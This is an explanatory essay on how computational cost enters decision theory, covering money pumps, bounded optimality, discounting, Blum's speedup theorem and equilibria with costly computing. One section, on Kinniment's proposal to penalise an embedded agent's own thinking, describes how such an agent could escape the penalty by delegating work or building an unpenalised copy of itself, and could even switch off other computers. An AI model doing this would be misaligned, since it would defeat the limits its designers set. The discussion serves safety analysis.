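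The agent now has its original machine, slowed down by 27 steps on every input. The machine's average running time has risen from 20 steps to 47, even though every swap was an improvement by the agent's rule. The trader can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

An agent who knew the trader's plan could refuse to start. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple money pump, but describes another that works on agents who think ahead. In a version for these machines, the trader announces three offers in advance and stops as soon as the agent accepts one. The first offer is X with 9 idle steps, the second is ordinary Y, and the third is ordinary Z. If the agent refuses all three, it keeps ordinary X.

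The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take Z because it prefers Z to X. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between Y and Z, and the agent would take Y. The first offer is then in effect a choice between Y and the slowed-down X, which takes 19, 29 and 39 steps. The agent takes the slowed-down X because it is faster than Y on inputs 1 and 2, and so ends up with a machine that is slower on every input than the original X, which it could have kept.

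A utility defined on cost avoids circular preferences because it ranks machines by a single number. X, Y and Z each take 1, 2 or 3 steps with equal probability. If utility depends only on the output and the number of steps, the three machines have the same expected utility, no matter how utility varies with the number of steps. The agent is therefore indifferent among them and won't accept idle steps in exchange for a swap. If steps on input 1 matter twice as much as steps on the others, the weighted totals for X, Y and Z are 7, 8 and 9, so the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z.

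The majority rule goes wrong because it ignores how much faster one machine is than another. X beats Y by one step on each of two inputs but loses by two steps on the third. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in 1785. Each input corresponds to a voter who ranks the machines from fastest to slowest. *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (2023) attributes Condorcet's paradox mainly to the information lost when a method uses only the order of the options.

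Replacing majority rule with another way of combining the orders would not help much. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's result. Suppose a rule ranks three or more machines using only their order of speed on each input, compares any two without regard to the rest, and prefers a machine that is faster on every input. Arrow's theorem implies that either one input overrides all the others, or the rule fails to give a transitive ranking for some step counts.

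Researchers compare programs by counting wins. Liu, Gehrlein and colleagues (2019), in *Paradoxes in Numerical Comparison of Optimization Algorithms*, found that three standard search methods in MATLAB beat one another in a circle. They gave each method the same computing budget and compared the quality of the solutions it found, not its speed. The genetic algorithm beat particle swarm optimisation by three problems to two, particle swarm beat simulated annealing by the same margin, and so did simulated annealing against the genetic algorithm. The researchers picked the problems from a larger set to show that this can happen, so the result doesn't show how often it does.

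They also derive a formula for the chance of a circle if all six orders of three programs are equally likely on each problem. With three problems, the chance is one in 18. Real programs are rarely so evenly matched, and there is no circle if one program beats each of the others on most problems.

Circles also arise when people combine running time with other measures of performance. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses published results for language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It takes three measures at a time, from a list that includes accuracy, running time and length of output, and prefers whichever of two models does better on at least two of them. In 51 of the 57 subjects, some choice of three measures and three models produced a circle. A subject counts even if only one of its many combinations produced a circle, and that combination need not include running time.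 Still, anyone who ranks models this way can't count on getting a consistent order.

A tolerance for small differences can cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent chooses the more accurate of two machines if their running times differ by less than 50 steps, and the faster one otherwise. One machine takes 100 steps and is right 95 percent of the time, a second takes 140 and is right 96 percent, and a third takes 180 and is right 97 percent. The agent prefers the 140-step machine to the 100-step one, and the 180-step machine to the 140-step one, because each is more accurate and only 40 steps slower. But it prefers the 100-step machine to the 180-step one, because the 100-step machine is 80 steps faster.

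If all three machines are output-equivalent, accuracy can't break the ties, so the agent is indifferent between 100 and 140 steps, and between 140 and 180, but still prefers 100 to 180. This violates transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump does not cover such cases, although Gustafsson has tried to extend it to them with lotteries. Halpern and Pass's coarse cost also ignores some small differences, but it avoids the problem because it counts each machine's steps from zero, not from another machine's total. If only steps after the 150th have a cost, the agent is indifferent between 100 and 140 steps and prefers both to 180.

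## Wanting speed for itself and wanting what speed brings

An agent that loses 0.0001 of utility per step prefers a 100-step machine to a 10,000-step one with the same output, and the formula is the same whatever the reason. If the agent wants fewer steps because they mean a shorter wait or a lower electricity bill, its preference for speed is *instrumental*. An agent with an *intrinsic* preference for speed would want fewer steps even if they brought nothing else.

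### Slow programs in a changing world

The instrumental view is clearest in a theory that leaves computing steps out of the utility function. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, describes a program that runs on a particular computer and acts in an environment. At each moment the program receives an observation and the computer performs an action, which may be to do nothing if the program is still working. That action and the environment's current state determine its next state. Utility depends only on the history of the environment's states.

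The value of a program l on a computer M in an environment E, written V(l, M, E), is the utility of the history that results from running it. If the designer is unsure which environment the program will face, V is an average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher value:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

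A slow program has a lower value only if the environment gets worse while it computes. In chess, a program could in principle find the best move in every position by searching to the end of the game, but under tournament rules it would lose on time. The bounded-optimal program is the one that scores the most points on the available computer with the clock running.

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by address. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine jams if one arrives before it has dealt with the last. It reads the addresses with neural networks, and the slower networks are more accurate. In a simulation, the machine could run several networks in turn, from quickest to slowest, and use the best answer it had when the next letter arrived. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best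 single network on the same hardware. The quick networks are useful only because the next letter might come soon. If letters always came an hour apart, the machine could run just the most accurate network.

The same trade-off appears in a smaller example, where one procedure takes five seconds and earns 0.5 and another takes seven seconds and earns 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the first procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. The second finishes in time with probability 0.3 and earns 0.21 on average. But if the agent knows that the deadline is ten seconds away, both procedures will finish in time and the second is better.

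Sometimes delay costs a fixed amount per second, as when a taxi is waiting. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is then the single procedure with the highest value of q − ct, where q is the quality of its answer, t its running time in seconds and c the cost per second. This formula has the same form as a payoff minus a fixed charge for each step of computation. So if an agent's choices fit the formula, we can't tell from them whether it dislikes computing itself or only dislikes keeping the taxi waiting.

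### Payoffs that shrink while the agent computes

Economists usually assume that people value a dollar next year less than a dollar today. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) apply the same idea to computing in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*. They multiply a player's payoff by (1 − δ)^t, where t is the number of steps the player's machine takes and δ is a small discount rate.

The discount rate can represent a player's patience or the power of its computer. Suppose two players are equally patient, and each values a payoff half as much after one second. If one player's computer performs a million operations a second and the other's performs a trillion, their discount rates per operation are roughly one in a million and one in a trillion, so the player with the faster computer is in effect more patient.

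For small delays, discounting works much like a charge per step. With a payoff of 10 and a rate of 0.00001, a 100-step machine is worth 9.99 and a 10,000-step machine is worth 9.05. The linear charge gave 9.99 and 9.00. But the two methods rank the machines differently when both lead to a loss of 10. The linear charge makes them worth −10.01 and −11, so the agent still prefers the faster one. Discounting makes them worth −9.99 and −9.05, so the agent prefers the slower one, which an agent that disliked steps in themselves would have no reason to do. Fortnow and Santhanam accept that discounting leads players to put off losses, although their theorems cover only nonnegative payoffs.

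They use discounting to solve a puzzle about a game that Ben-Sasson and colleagues introduced. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, before discounting. If computing took no time, Bob would always win. In practice, Alice should be able to win by sending a number too long to factor.

In the discounted game, Bob's discount rate is Alice's raised to some power c. If Alice's rate is one in a thousand and c is 2, Bob's is one in a million, so he can compute about a thousand times as long as Alice for the same loss. Fortnow and Santhanam look for pairs of machines that remain in equilibrium as both rates shrink towards zero, which would happen if computers kept getting faster.

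The result depends on how hard it is to factor typical numbers, not just the worst ones. Suppose some program can factor nearly all the numbers Alice can generate quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of their length. Then, if c is large enough, Bob gets 2 and Alice gets 1 in every equilibrium. If instead Alice can quickly generate numbers that no such program can factor, there is an equilibrium in which she gets 2. She sends a long random number, and Bob gives up at once because he prefers getting 1 now to getting 2 after a very long computation.

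Bob's advantage in computing power also matters. If he and Alice have the same discount rate, Alice can win even if factoring is only moderately hard, meaning that the steps required grow slightly faster than the length of the number.

There is also an equilibrium in which Bob wins even though factoring is hard. His machine factors any number it receives, however long that takes, so Alice can't gain by sending a long one and sends 2. Fortnow and Santhanam expect Alice to avoid this outcome, since she moves first and can steer play towards the equilibrium better for her.

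They conclude that Alice should win in practice, because computer scientists generally believe that factoring is hard. Nobody has proved this, and a recent report gives some reason for caution. Much of today's encryption relies on factoring being hard, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that British officials have confirmed a new discovery affecting encryption algorithms in current use, but would not identify the algorithms.

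### Three tests

Three thought experiments, none taken from these papers, can help separate intrinsic from instrumental preferences. They again use machines A and B, which give the same right answer, A after 100 steps and B after 10,000.

- **Hold every output until noon.** Both machines finish well before then, so A's answer no longer arrives earlier than B's.
- **Refund the energy and money used.** B's answer still arrives later, but it no longer costs the agent more.
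- **Let another machine do the work.** The agent can run B itself or have another machine run it, with the same delay and the same bill.

| What the agent wants | Outputs held until noon | Energy and money refunded | B run by another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier answer | Indifferent between A and B | Prefers A | Indifferent to who runs B |
| A lower bill | Prefers A | Indifferent between A and B | Indifferent to who runs B |
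| Fewer steps on its own machine | Prefers A | Prefers A | Prefers the other machine |
| Fewer steps on any machine | Prefers A | Prefers A | Indifferent to who runs B |

Many agents want both an earlier answer and a lower bill. Such an agent prefers A in each of the first two tests, as does an agent with an intrinsic preference. An experimenter can tell them apart by holding the outputs and refunding the costs in a single test, which leaves the first agent with no reason to prefer A.

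The refund has to cover everything a shorter computation saves. Fortnow and Santhanam point out that a player who finishes early can use the spare time for other things, even if the game isn't over. An agent might prefer A because it leaves the computer free until noon. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to lend the agent a second computer while B runs.

The tests apply to an agent's reasons, which its utility function may not show. If Fortnow and Santhanam's players had to wait until noon for their payoffs, the formula would still give A the higher utility, because it counts computing time. But the economic argument for the formula would no longer apply, since both payoffs would arrive at noon.

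A bounded-optimal agent is indifferent between A and B when an experimenter keeps the outputs the same and makes up for the resources used, because the environment then has the same history either way. If the environment includes the agent's own computer, however, the history with B contains an extra 9,900 steps, and a utility function over histories can assign lower utility to it for that reason. So Russell and Subramanian's framework can represent an intrinsic preference for speed, but only by treating the agent's computing as part of the environment.

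### Whose computation counts

An agent that dislikes only its own steps has a strong incentive to hand its work to something else. Suppose it loses 0.0001 utility per step, and that sending a number to another machine and reading the reply takes 20 steps. The agent's utility is 9.998 if the other machine runs B and 9.99 if the agent runs A itself. It would therefore rather have the other machine take 10,000 steps than take 100 itself, and would accept a further loss of up to 0.008 in utility to do so.

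The agent can also do the work before its steps are counted and store the results. A table that records whether each odd number below 2^64 is prime needs one bit per number, or a little over a million terabytes. If the cost function counts only the steps taken after the input arrives, it leaves out the work of filling this table.

Fortnow and Santhanam found that a table of this kind can reverse the result of the factoring game. In the equilibrium that Alice wins, Bob can't gain by switching to any one fixed program as the discount rates shrink. But if he may choose a different program for each pair of rates, and his computer is fast enough relative to Alice's, his machine's table of rules can include the factors of every number Alice might send. The machine then finds the answer in about the time it takes to read the number, so Bob wins even if factoring is hard.

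His machine grows exponentially as Alice's discount rate falls, and Fortnow and Santhanam consider it clearly infeasible when the rate is small. They suggest limiting the size of the machines a player may switch to. If the limit grows only as a fixed power of one over Alice's rate, she can win again, unless factoring is easy for machines designed separately for each length of number.

Delegation is a practical problem for anyone who wants to make an AI system think less. In the forum post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment (2022) proposes a utility function that penalises an agent for its own thinking. An *embedded agent* is one whose thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on. Kinniment worries that designers rarely specify a goal perfectly, and that an agent that searches very hard for the best plan is likely to find one that exploits mistakes in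 the goal. The penalty may lead the agent to settle for a plan that is good enough.

Kinniment illustrates this with a slot machine that prints tickets with random values between 0 and 1. The player pays c for each ticket and can cash in only the best one. If the best ticket so far is worth u, another has a 1 − u chance of beating it, by (1 − u)/2 on average, so buying it adds (1 − u)²/2 to the player's expected winnings. The player should stop once u is above 1 − √(2c). At a price of 0.005 that threshold is 0.9, and at 0.02 it is 0.8. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, even the first isn't worth buying. The player always maximises expected utility, but a higher price makes the player accept a worse ticket.

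One commenter on the post objected that the agent could build a copy of itself without the penalty, since it would want only itself, and not "its children", to think efficiently. The commenter thought that making the agent care about the thinking of every agent it creates or helps to create would be hard and might limit what the agent could do, but might be possible.

Kinniment replied that a flawed penalty might still be useful. Until the agent has delegated something, the penalty still applies to its thinking, so it may take the first acceptable action it finds, which may not be the one that escapes the penalty. This argument is plausible for a single decision but much weaker over many. As the post acknowledges, if the chance of escape is the same at every decision, escape becomes almost certain in the long run. At 1 percent per decision, the chance is 63 percent after 100 decisions and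 over 99 percent after 500. A partial escape also reduces the penalty on thinking, so the agent searches harder and is more likely to find a complete escape.

If the penalty covers computing steps on every machine, the agent has a reason to switch off other people's computers. A designer would want to penalize the agent for work it delegates but not for computing that would have happened anyway, which requires judging what the agent caused. Kinniment notes a similar difficulty in holding an agent responsible for its successors' thinking but not for all future human thinking.

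Another commenter suggested penalizing the use of *negentropy* instead of computing time or energy, so that the system would be "genuinely bounded". Negentropy measures how far a system is from complete disorder, and irreversible processes use it up. A penalty on all the negentropy a plan uses would also cover delegated work, but it would not penalize slowness itself. By Landauer's principle, erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, which a reversible computation can in theory avoid. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, finds that a neural network could in principle perform its linear operations reversibly, but not its non-linear ones. A long reversible computation could therefore use less negentropy than a short one that erases a lot of information.

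An agent that only wants earlier answers doesn't have this problem, because it has to wait for the answer whoever computes it. An agent that wants a lower electricity bill may still delegate the computation if somebody else will pay for the electricity. A designer can prevent that by charging the agent for the electricity wherever the work is done, which is usually easier than tracing every computation the agent caused.

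### What a faster computer is worth

Halpern and Pass measure the value of speed by how much it raises the expected utility of the best available machine. They define a *p-speedup* as a change of computer that replaces the complexity function C with a new one, C′, such that, for every machine and input,

C′ ≤ C ≤ p(C′)

No machine gets slower, and p limits how much faster any machine can get. For a doubling of speed, p(c) = 2c, so each machine's new cost is at least half its old cost. The value of the speedup is the highest expected utility the agent could reach after any such change, minus the highest it can reach now.

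For an agent that can choose between A and B, doubling the computer's speed cuts A's cost from 100 to 50 and raises the best attainable utility from 9.99 to 9.995, a gain of 0.005. If only B, the slower program, is available, the same speedup cuts its cost from 10,000 to 5,000 and raises utility from 9.00 to 9.50, a gain a hundred times as large.

A speedup can also change which machine is best. Suppose the charge is 0.006 per step and the agent can also choose machine C, which takes five steps and is right 95 percent of the time. C is worth 9.47 and A is worth 9.40, so the agent uses C. Doubling the speed raises A to 9.70, and the agent switches to it. The speedup is worth 0.23, mostly because it makes it worthwhile to use a machine that is always right.

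With a deadline, a speedup may be worth nothing unless it is large enough to meet the deadline. Suppose the agent has only B, and a right answer is worth 10 within 1,000 steps and nothing later. Doubling the speed is worth nothing, because the answer would still take 5,000 steps, but a tenfold speedup is worth the full 10. For an agent that enjoys computing, no speedup is worth anything, since its best option under the definition is to leave its computer as it is.

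These figures assume that a faster computer lowers the cost the agent cares about. If the cost is in seconds, a processor that runs twice as fast halves it. If the agent minds the steps themselves, the same processor doesn't help, because B still takes 10,000 steps. Russell and Subramanian remark that instead of making the computer k times faster, one could imagine slowing the whole environment by a factor of k. Either change lets an agent that wants speed only for what it brings compute more before the environment changes, but neither helps an agent that dislikes the steps themselves.

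Speed can also make up for missing information. Russell and Subramanian describe a program for an agent that doesn't know when its deadline will fall. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. In one of their examples, if this program runs on a computer four times as fast, its answer at every moment is at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual distribution of deadlines.

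Help from someone else can have the same effect as a faster computer. Halpern and Pass define the value of a conversation as the increase in the agent's best attainable expected utility when it can exchange messages with an informant. The agent's own computing can lower its utility, but the informant's computing does not. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. Its expected utility without help is 1, but seven yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the number, so the conversation is worth 99 if computing doesn't lower utility. If the informant instead sends the product of two large primes and reveals the number only if the agent can factor that product, the conversation may be worth almost nothing.

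In a *zero-knowledge proof*, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the prover can show that a number is the product of two primes without revealing the primes. Nothing else is revealed because a program called a simulator could have generated the same kind of conversation without the prover. The proof has precision p if the simulator needs at most p(t) steps to reproduce what a verifier sees in t steps. Halpern and Pass prove that talking to the prover is then worth no more than a p-speedup. They assume that the agent already knows the statement is true, knows every machine's output and complexity, and never prefers to compute more. Roughly, such an agent could run the simulator instead of talking to the prover, and a p-speedup would make up for the extra steps. If the simulator takes at most twice as long as the conversation,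 the conversation is worth no more than doubling the computer's speed.

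## Whether there is always a fastest machine to choose

Halpern and Pass value a faster computer by comparing the highest expected utility an agent can reach with and without it. An agent choosing among three machines always has a best one, but an agent that can choose any program may not, even if its preferences are coherent. Similarly, someone who always prefers more money to less has coherent preferences, even though there is no amount they would like best.

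### Functions with no fastest program

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program. Peter van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, gives a general form of the theorem. Let R be any computable function with R(t) > t for every t. Then there is a computable function f, defined on every input, such that for every program P that computes f, another program Q also computes f, and

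R(steps Q takes on x) ≤ steps P takes on x

for all but finitely many inputs x.

R is the margin of improvement, and we can choose it as large as we like before finding f. If R(t) = 2t, Q takes at most half as many steps as P on all but finitely many inputs. If R(t) = 2^t, Q takes at most 19 steps wherever P takes a million, again with finitely many exceptions. Since Q also computes f, the theorem applies to Q too, so the improvements never end.

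The theorem also applies to measures other than the number of steps. The blog post *Favorite Theorems* (2005) lists Blum's two conditions for a measure of resource use. The amount a program uses on an input must be defined exactly when the program halts on that input, and a computer must be able to check whether the amount equals a given number. Memory use meets both conditions, so an agent that wants to save memory can face the same problem.

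The proof builds f to rule out fast programs one at a time. It numbers all programs and, on each input, gives each program a step limit, with smaller limits further down the list. If a program finishes within its limit, the proof defines f to differ from that program's output. Any program that computes f must therefore exceed its limit on almost every input.

Computing f this way is slow, mainly because of the large allowances at the top of the list. But the construction rules out each program at most once, so beyond some input the first hundred programs no longer affect f. A new program can store the values of f up to that input in a table and ignore the first hundred programs from then on. If P is number 50 on the list, its running time exceeds the 50th allowance, while the new program's running time depends only on the allowances after the 100th, which are far smaller.

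It is hard to know how long the table must be, because some of the first hundred programs will never drop out and there is no general way to tell which. Van Emde Boas reports Blum's later proof that, if the margin is large enough, no procedure can turn every program for f into one that is faster by that margin.

A programmer could instead store only the number of programs among the first hundred that will eventually drop out. The new program is then small, but it is slow up to some unknown input. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that for large margins, no computable limit bounds both the size of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it fails to beat the old one by the margin. Van Emde Boas remarks that a program that becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10^1000 is worthless in practice.

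Blum's f is also "an artificial construction", according to *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016). Matrix multiplication may be a more natural example. A commenter on *Favorite Theorems* cites a proof by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd that there is no best algorithm among those that reduce one large multiplication to several smaller ones. For any such algorithm, there is another whose running time grows slightly more slowly. The proof does not rule out a best algorithm of some other kind. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), it is not known in general whether a given computation has a program that is optimal up to a constant factor.

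### Agents without a best machine

Blum's theorem implies that no program is best for an agent that wants to compute f and prefers whichever program is faster on all but finitely many inputs. This preference is transitive. If one program is faster than a second, and the second is faster than a third, each with finitely many exceptions, then the first is faster than the third with finitely many exceptions. A trader therefore can't sell the agent a series of upgrades that ends with the program it started with, but could keep selling it faster programs forever.

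This preference is odd, though, because the agent ignores a machine's speed on any finite set of inputs, and it will only ever face finitely many. It would therefore accept an "upgrade" that was slower on every input it received.

An agent that averages running time over a fixed probability distribution also counts the finitely many inputs that Blum's theorem ignores. Suppose P takes 1,000 steps on every input, while Q takes a million steps on the first thousand inputs and ten on all the others. Q is faster on all but finitely many inputs. But if the first thousand inputs have a combined probability of 99 percent, Q averages about 990,000 steps, and the agent prefers P. Blum's theorem therefore does not settle whether this agent has a best machine.

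With infinitely many possible inputs, an agent may have no best machine to choose. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A right answer adds 10 to utility, looking up a stored answer subtracts 1, and working one out subtracts 2. A machine that stores the first k answers has an expected utility of 9 − 1/2^k. No machine can store infinitely many answers, so whichever machine the agent picks, another that stores one more answer is better.

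### A best machine for finitely many inputs

A best machine exists if the agent can face only finitely many inputs, there are only finitely many possible outputs, the machines are deterministic, their costs are whole numbers, and the agent's utility is monotone, meaning that it never rises when cost rises.

Suppose there are two inputs and three possible outputs. Grouping the machines by their outputs on the two inputs gives at most nine groups. Within a group, the only relevant difference between machines is their pair of costs, one for each input. A pair is *minimal* if no other pair in the group is lower on one input and no higher on the other.

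Suppose some machine in the group has costs of 3 and 5. Any other minimal pair must have a first cost below 3 or a second cost below 5, since otherwise (3, 5) would beat it. At most one minimal pair has a first cost of 0, because if there were two, the one with the lower second cost would beat the other. The same is true for a first cost of 1 or 2, and for each second cost from 0 to 4. The group therefore has at most 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 minimal pairs.

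For every machine in the group, some machine with a minimal pair is at least as fast on both inputs, because non-negative whole numbers can't keep falling forever. If the agent's utility is monotone, switching to that machine never lowers its expected utility. The agent therefore needs to consider only one machine for each minimal pair in each group. This list is finite, and the machine on it with the highest expected utility is the best of all. The same argument works for any finite number of inputs because, by *Dickson's lemma*, any set of lists of n non-negative whole numbers has only finitely many minimal members.

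So even Blum's function has a best machine for an agent that will only see, say, 64-bit inputs. The argument doesn't show how to find that machine, and if the agent counts only steps, the machine may be an enormous lookup table.

Without these conditions, there may be no best machine to choose. If costs could be fractions, a group might contain machines costing 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/4, 1 + 1/8 and so on, with no cheapest one. Randomised machines can have average costs like these even if every run costs a whole number. If there were no limit on outputs, an agent paid a dollar per unit of the number it prints could always do better by printing a larger one, as long as the extra computing cost less than the extra pay.

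An agent that likes computing has no best machine if every extra step adds to its utility. For example, an agent that gains 0.0001 from each step can add 10,000 idle steps to any machine and gain another 1. An agent that enjoys only the first 1,000 steps and is indifferent to the rest does have a best machine.

### Making the count smaller by making steps bigger

An agent that counts steps also has to decide what one step is. In the 1960s, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *linear speedup theorem* in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. It shows that, for any constant c, if a Turing machine with several tapes takes f(n) steps on inputs of length n, another machine that uses more symbols gives the same output in at most f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps.

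The new machine packs many old cells into one. Suppose each of its symbols stands for a block of 60 old symbols. It first spends 2n + 3 steps rewriting the n-bit input in the new alphabet. Then it repeatedly reads the current block and its two neighbours, which contain every cell the old machine could reach in its next 60 steps, and makes the changes those 60 steps would have made. Each round takes six steps, so a computation that took a million steps on a 1,000-bit input now takes about 102,000.

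This requires the new machine to have a bigger table of rules. If the old machine used three symbols, the new one needs 3^60, or about 4 × 10^28, and its table has to cover them all. Nobody could build such a machine, and if someone did, each step would presumably take far longer.

If machines can use any alphabet, many ordinary problems also have no fastest machine. Whenever a problem takes far more than 2n steps on long inputs, where n is the input length, a machine with a larger alphabet can solve it in fewer. This speedup is only a constant factor, whereas Blum's speedups can be as large as we like, but it does not require an artificial function.

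A step count is thus a meaningful cost only for a fixed kind of computer. Leonid Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, notes that for this reason running time is robust only up to a constant factor. But the effect depends on the model of computing. Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) review Neil Jones's proof that programs in a simple programming language can solve more problems when given a constant factor more time. An agent that prefers a 100-step machine to a 10,000-step one should therefore check that both counts refer to the same computer, or count seconds or joules instead.

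### Whether the agent can tell that two machines are equivalent

Even if a fastest machine exists, the agent may not know which machines give the same output, because no procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Levin derives in a few lines. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can always tell which programs have it. Computing the same function as trial division is one such property.

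Halpern and Pass's players choose only among machines that halt, but even for these machines, no procedure can always decide whether two of them are output-equivalent. For any program P, we can build a machine that, on input n, runs P for n steps and outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 if not. This machine always halts, and it outputs 0 on every input if and only if P never halts. A procedure that could decide whether any two such machines are output-equivalent could therefore compare this one with a machine that always prints 0 and tell whether P ever halts. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

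If there are finitely many inputs, the agent could check that two machines give the same output by running both on every input. For 64-bit inputs, at a billion comparisons a second, that would take almost 600 years. In practice, people rely on proofs that particular programs are correct, such as those for trial division and the Agrawal-Kayal-Saxena primality test. Without a proof, an agent that prefers the faster of two equivalent machines may not know whether its preference applies, and has to act on its beliefs about the machines.

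### Settling for nearly the best

One solution is a coarse cost, such as one that makes the first T steps free. Players are then content with any protocol that finishes within T steps. If they strictly preferred less computing, they would run a protocol in place of a trusted go-between only if it was the optimal algorithm for its task, and Halpern and Pass point out that few algorithms are provably optimal. In the example with stored answers, making the first two units of cost free would make all the machines equally good, so each would be a best choice.

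But free steps don't help with Blum's function. Any program for f can be improved a million times in a row, with each improvement saving at least one step on almost every input. So every program for f takes at least a million steps on all but finitely many inputs, and the same argument works for any other number of steps.

Another solution is to accept a machine if no other machine's expected utility is higher by more than some small amount ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent in the stored-answers example can stop at seven answers, because storing more could add only 1/128 in total. Such a machine exists whenever expected utility has an upper limit, which it does not have for the agent that gains from every idle step.

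Halpern and Pass value information or a faster computer using the *supremum*, the lowest number that no machine's expected utility exceeds. With stored answers, it is 9. By comparing suprema, the agent can work out what an improvement is worth even if no machine reaches either value, but not which machine to run.

### Searching for the fastest provable program

For some problems, one program is at most a constant factor slower than any other. In 1973 Levin found such a program for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring, and he describes the idea again in the latest version of *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026). In a simple form, the method runs all programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time, checks whatever they output and stops at the first right answer. The constant is huge. If the best program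 is 100 bits long, the search may take 2^100 (about 10^30) times as long as that program.

Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced that factor with 5 and dropped the requirement that answers be quick to check. His algorithm starts from a program or formal specification of what to compute, and divides its time among three tasks:

- With 10 percent of its time, it goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. Whenever one proves that some program p is equivalent to the original and never takes more than t(x) steps on an input x, it adds p and t to a list.
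- With another 10 percent, it calculates these time limits for the input at hand, and notes which program has the lowest.
- With the remaining 80 percent, it runs that program for 1 step, then afresh for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever it finds a lower limit. It stops when a program finishes.

For every program p with such a proof, the algorithm's running time on x is at most

5·t(x) + d·(time to calculate t(x)) + c

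where c and d depend on p but not on x. On long enough inputs the first term usually dominates. If someone could prove that a much faster way to multiply matrices exists, Hutter's algorithm would already be nearly as fast on very large matrices, without anyone having to supply the new method.

The other terms are enormous. Hutter's formula for c includes 2 raised to the length of the proof, so a proof of only 1,000 bits makes c larger than 10^300. If the algorithm starts from an ordinary program, then on any input of practical size it will almost certainly finish running that program before the search finds anything better. The result would be the original program, running up to about five times slower. The search could carry on from one input to the next, so the agent would incur c only once, but c is too large for even that to be practical.

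Hutter's result is consistent with Blum's because Hutter's algorithm ignores programs that it can't prove correct. On Blum's function, some program beats Hutter's algorithm by far more than a constant factor. The formal system can't contain a proof that this program is correct, because if it did, the algorithm would eventually find the proof and come within a constant factor of the program's speed.

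Van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the formal system can't prove Hutter's algorithm correct either. Such a proof would also establish that the system is free of contradictions, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. An agent that accepted only machines it could prove correct in that system would have to reject Hutter's algorithm.

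## Stable play among players who pay for computing

A single agent only has to find a machine that is best for it. With two players, there may be no equilibrium even if each has a best reply to anything the other might choose. If computing lowers a player's utility, this can remove the equilibria of an ordinary game or create new ones.

### Threats that nobody carries out

In Rubinstein's infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, players prefer the machine with fewer states only when two machines earn the same average payoff. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

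Suppose both players use a "grim" machine with two states. It cooperates in the first state until the opponent defects, then moves to the second state and defects forever. If states were free, this would be an equilibrium, because a player who defected would get 3 once and at most 0 in every later round. Their long-run average would be at most 0, compared with 2 from continued cooperation.

But neither machine ever enters its second state, because nobody defects. Each player can therefore delete that state, still average 2, and save the fee for it. The remaining machine always cooperates, so the other player's best reply is to defect in every round. Tit for tat also has two states in this model and fails for the same reason.

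Deleting the state changes the machine's moves against some opponents, whereas swapping one error-free primality test for a faster one never changes the output. The grim machine and the machine that always cooperates make the same moves against a cooperative opponent but not against one who defects, so they are not output-equivalent. A player who switched only between output-equivalent machines would keep the grim machine, since no one-state machine matches its moves against every opponent. Players who pay for computing drop the threat because they ignore how their machines would respond to moves that never happen.

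Rubinstein's solution is stricter than a Nash equilibrium because neither player may want to change machines at the start or at any later round. Every state must therefore recur, and a threat can survive only if the state that carries it out is also used regularly. Rubinstein compares this requirement to the way institutions and human abilities tend to decay without regular use.

Taking turns meets this standard. Player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, then they swap, and each averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Each machine has a defecting state, which it leaves only after the opponent has cooperated, and a cooperating state that lasts one round. A player who refuses to cooperate when its turn comes gets 0 instead of −1, but the opponent's machine keeps defecting until the player cooperates, and the delay lowers the player's average. Neither player can delete the defecting state, because the machine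 uses it both to punish refusals and to make half of its normal moves.

### Which payoffs survive

If the number of states didn't matter, the players could sustain any rational mixture of the four outcomes that gave each of them an average of at least 0, including constant cooperation, which gives each player 2. Rubinstein proves that the tie-break rules out constant cooperation and leaves only two kinds of payoff. Either both players average 0, or both have positive averages that add up to 2, as when they take turns cooperating.

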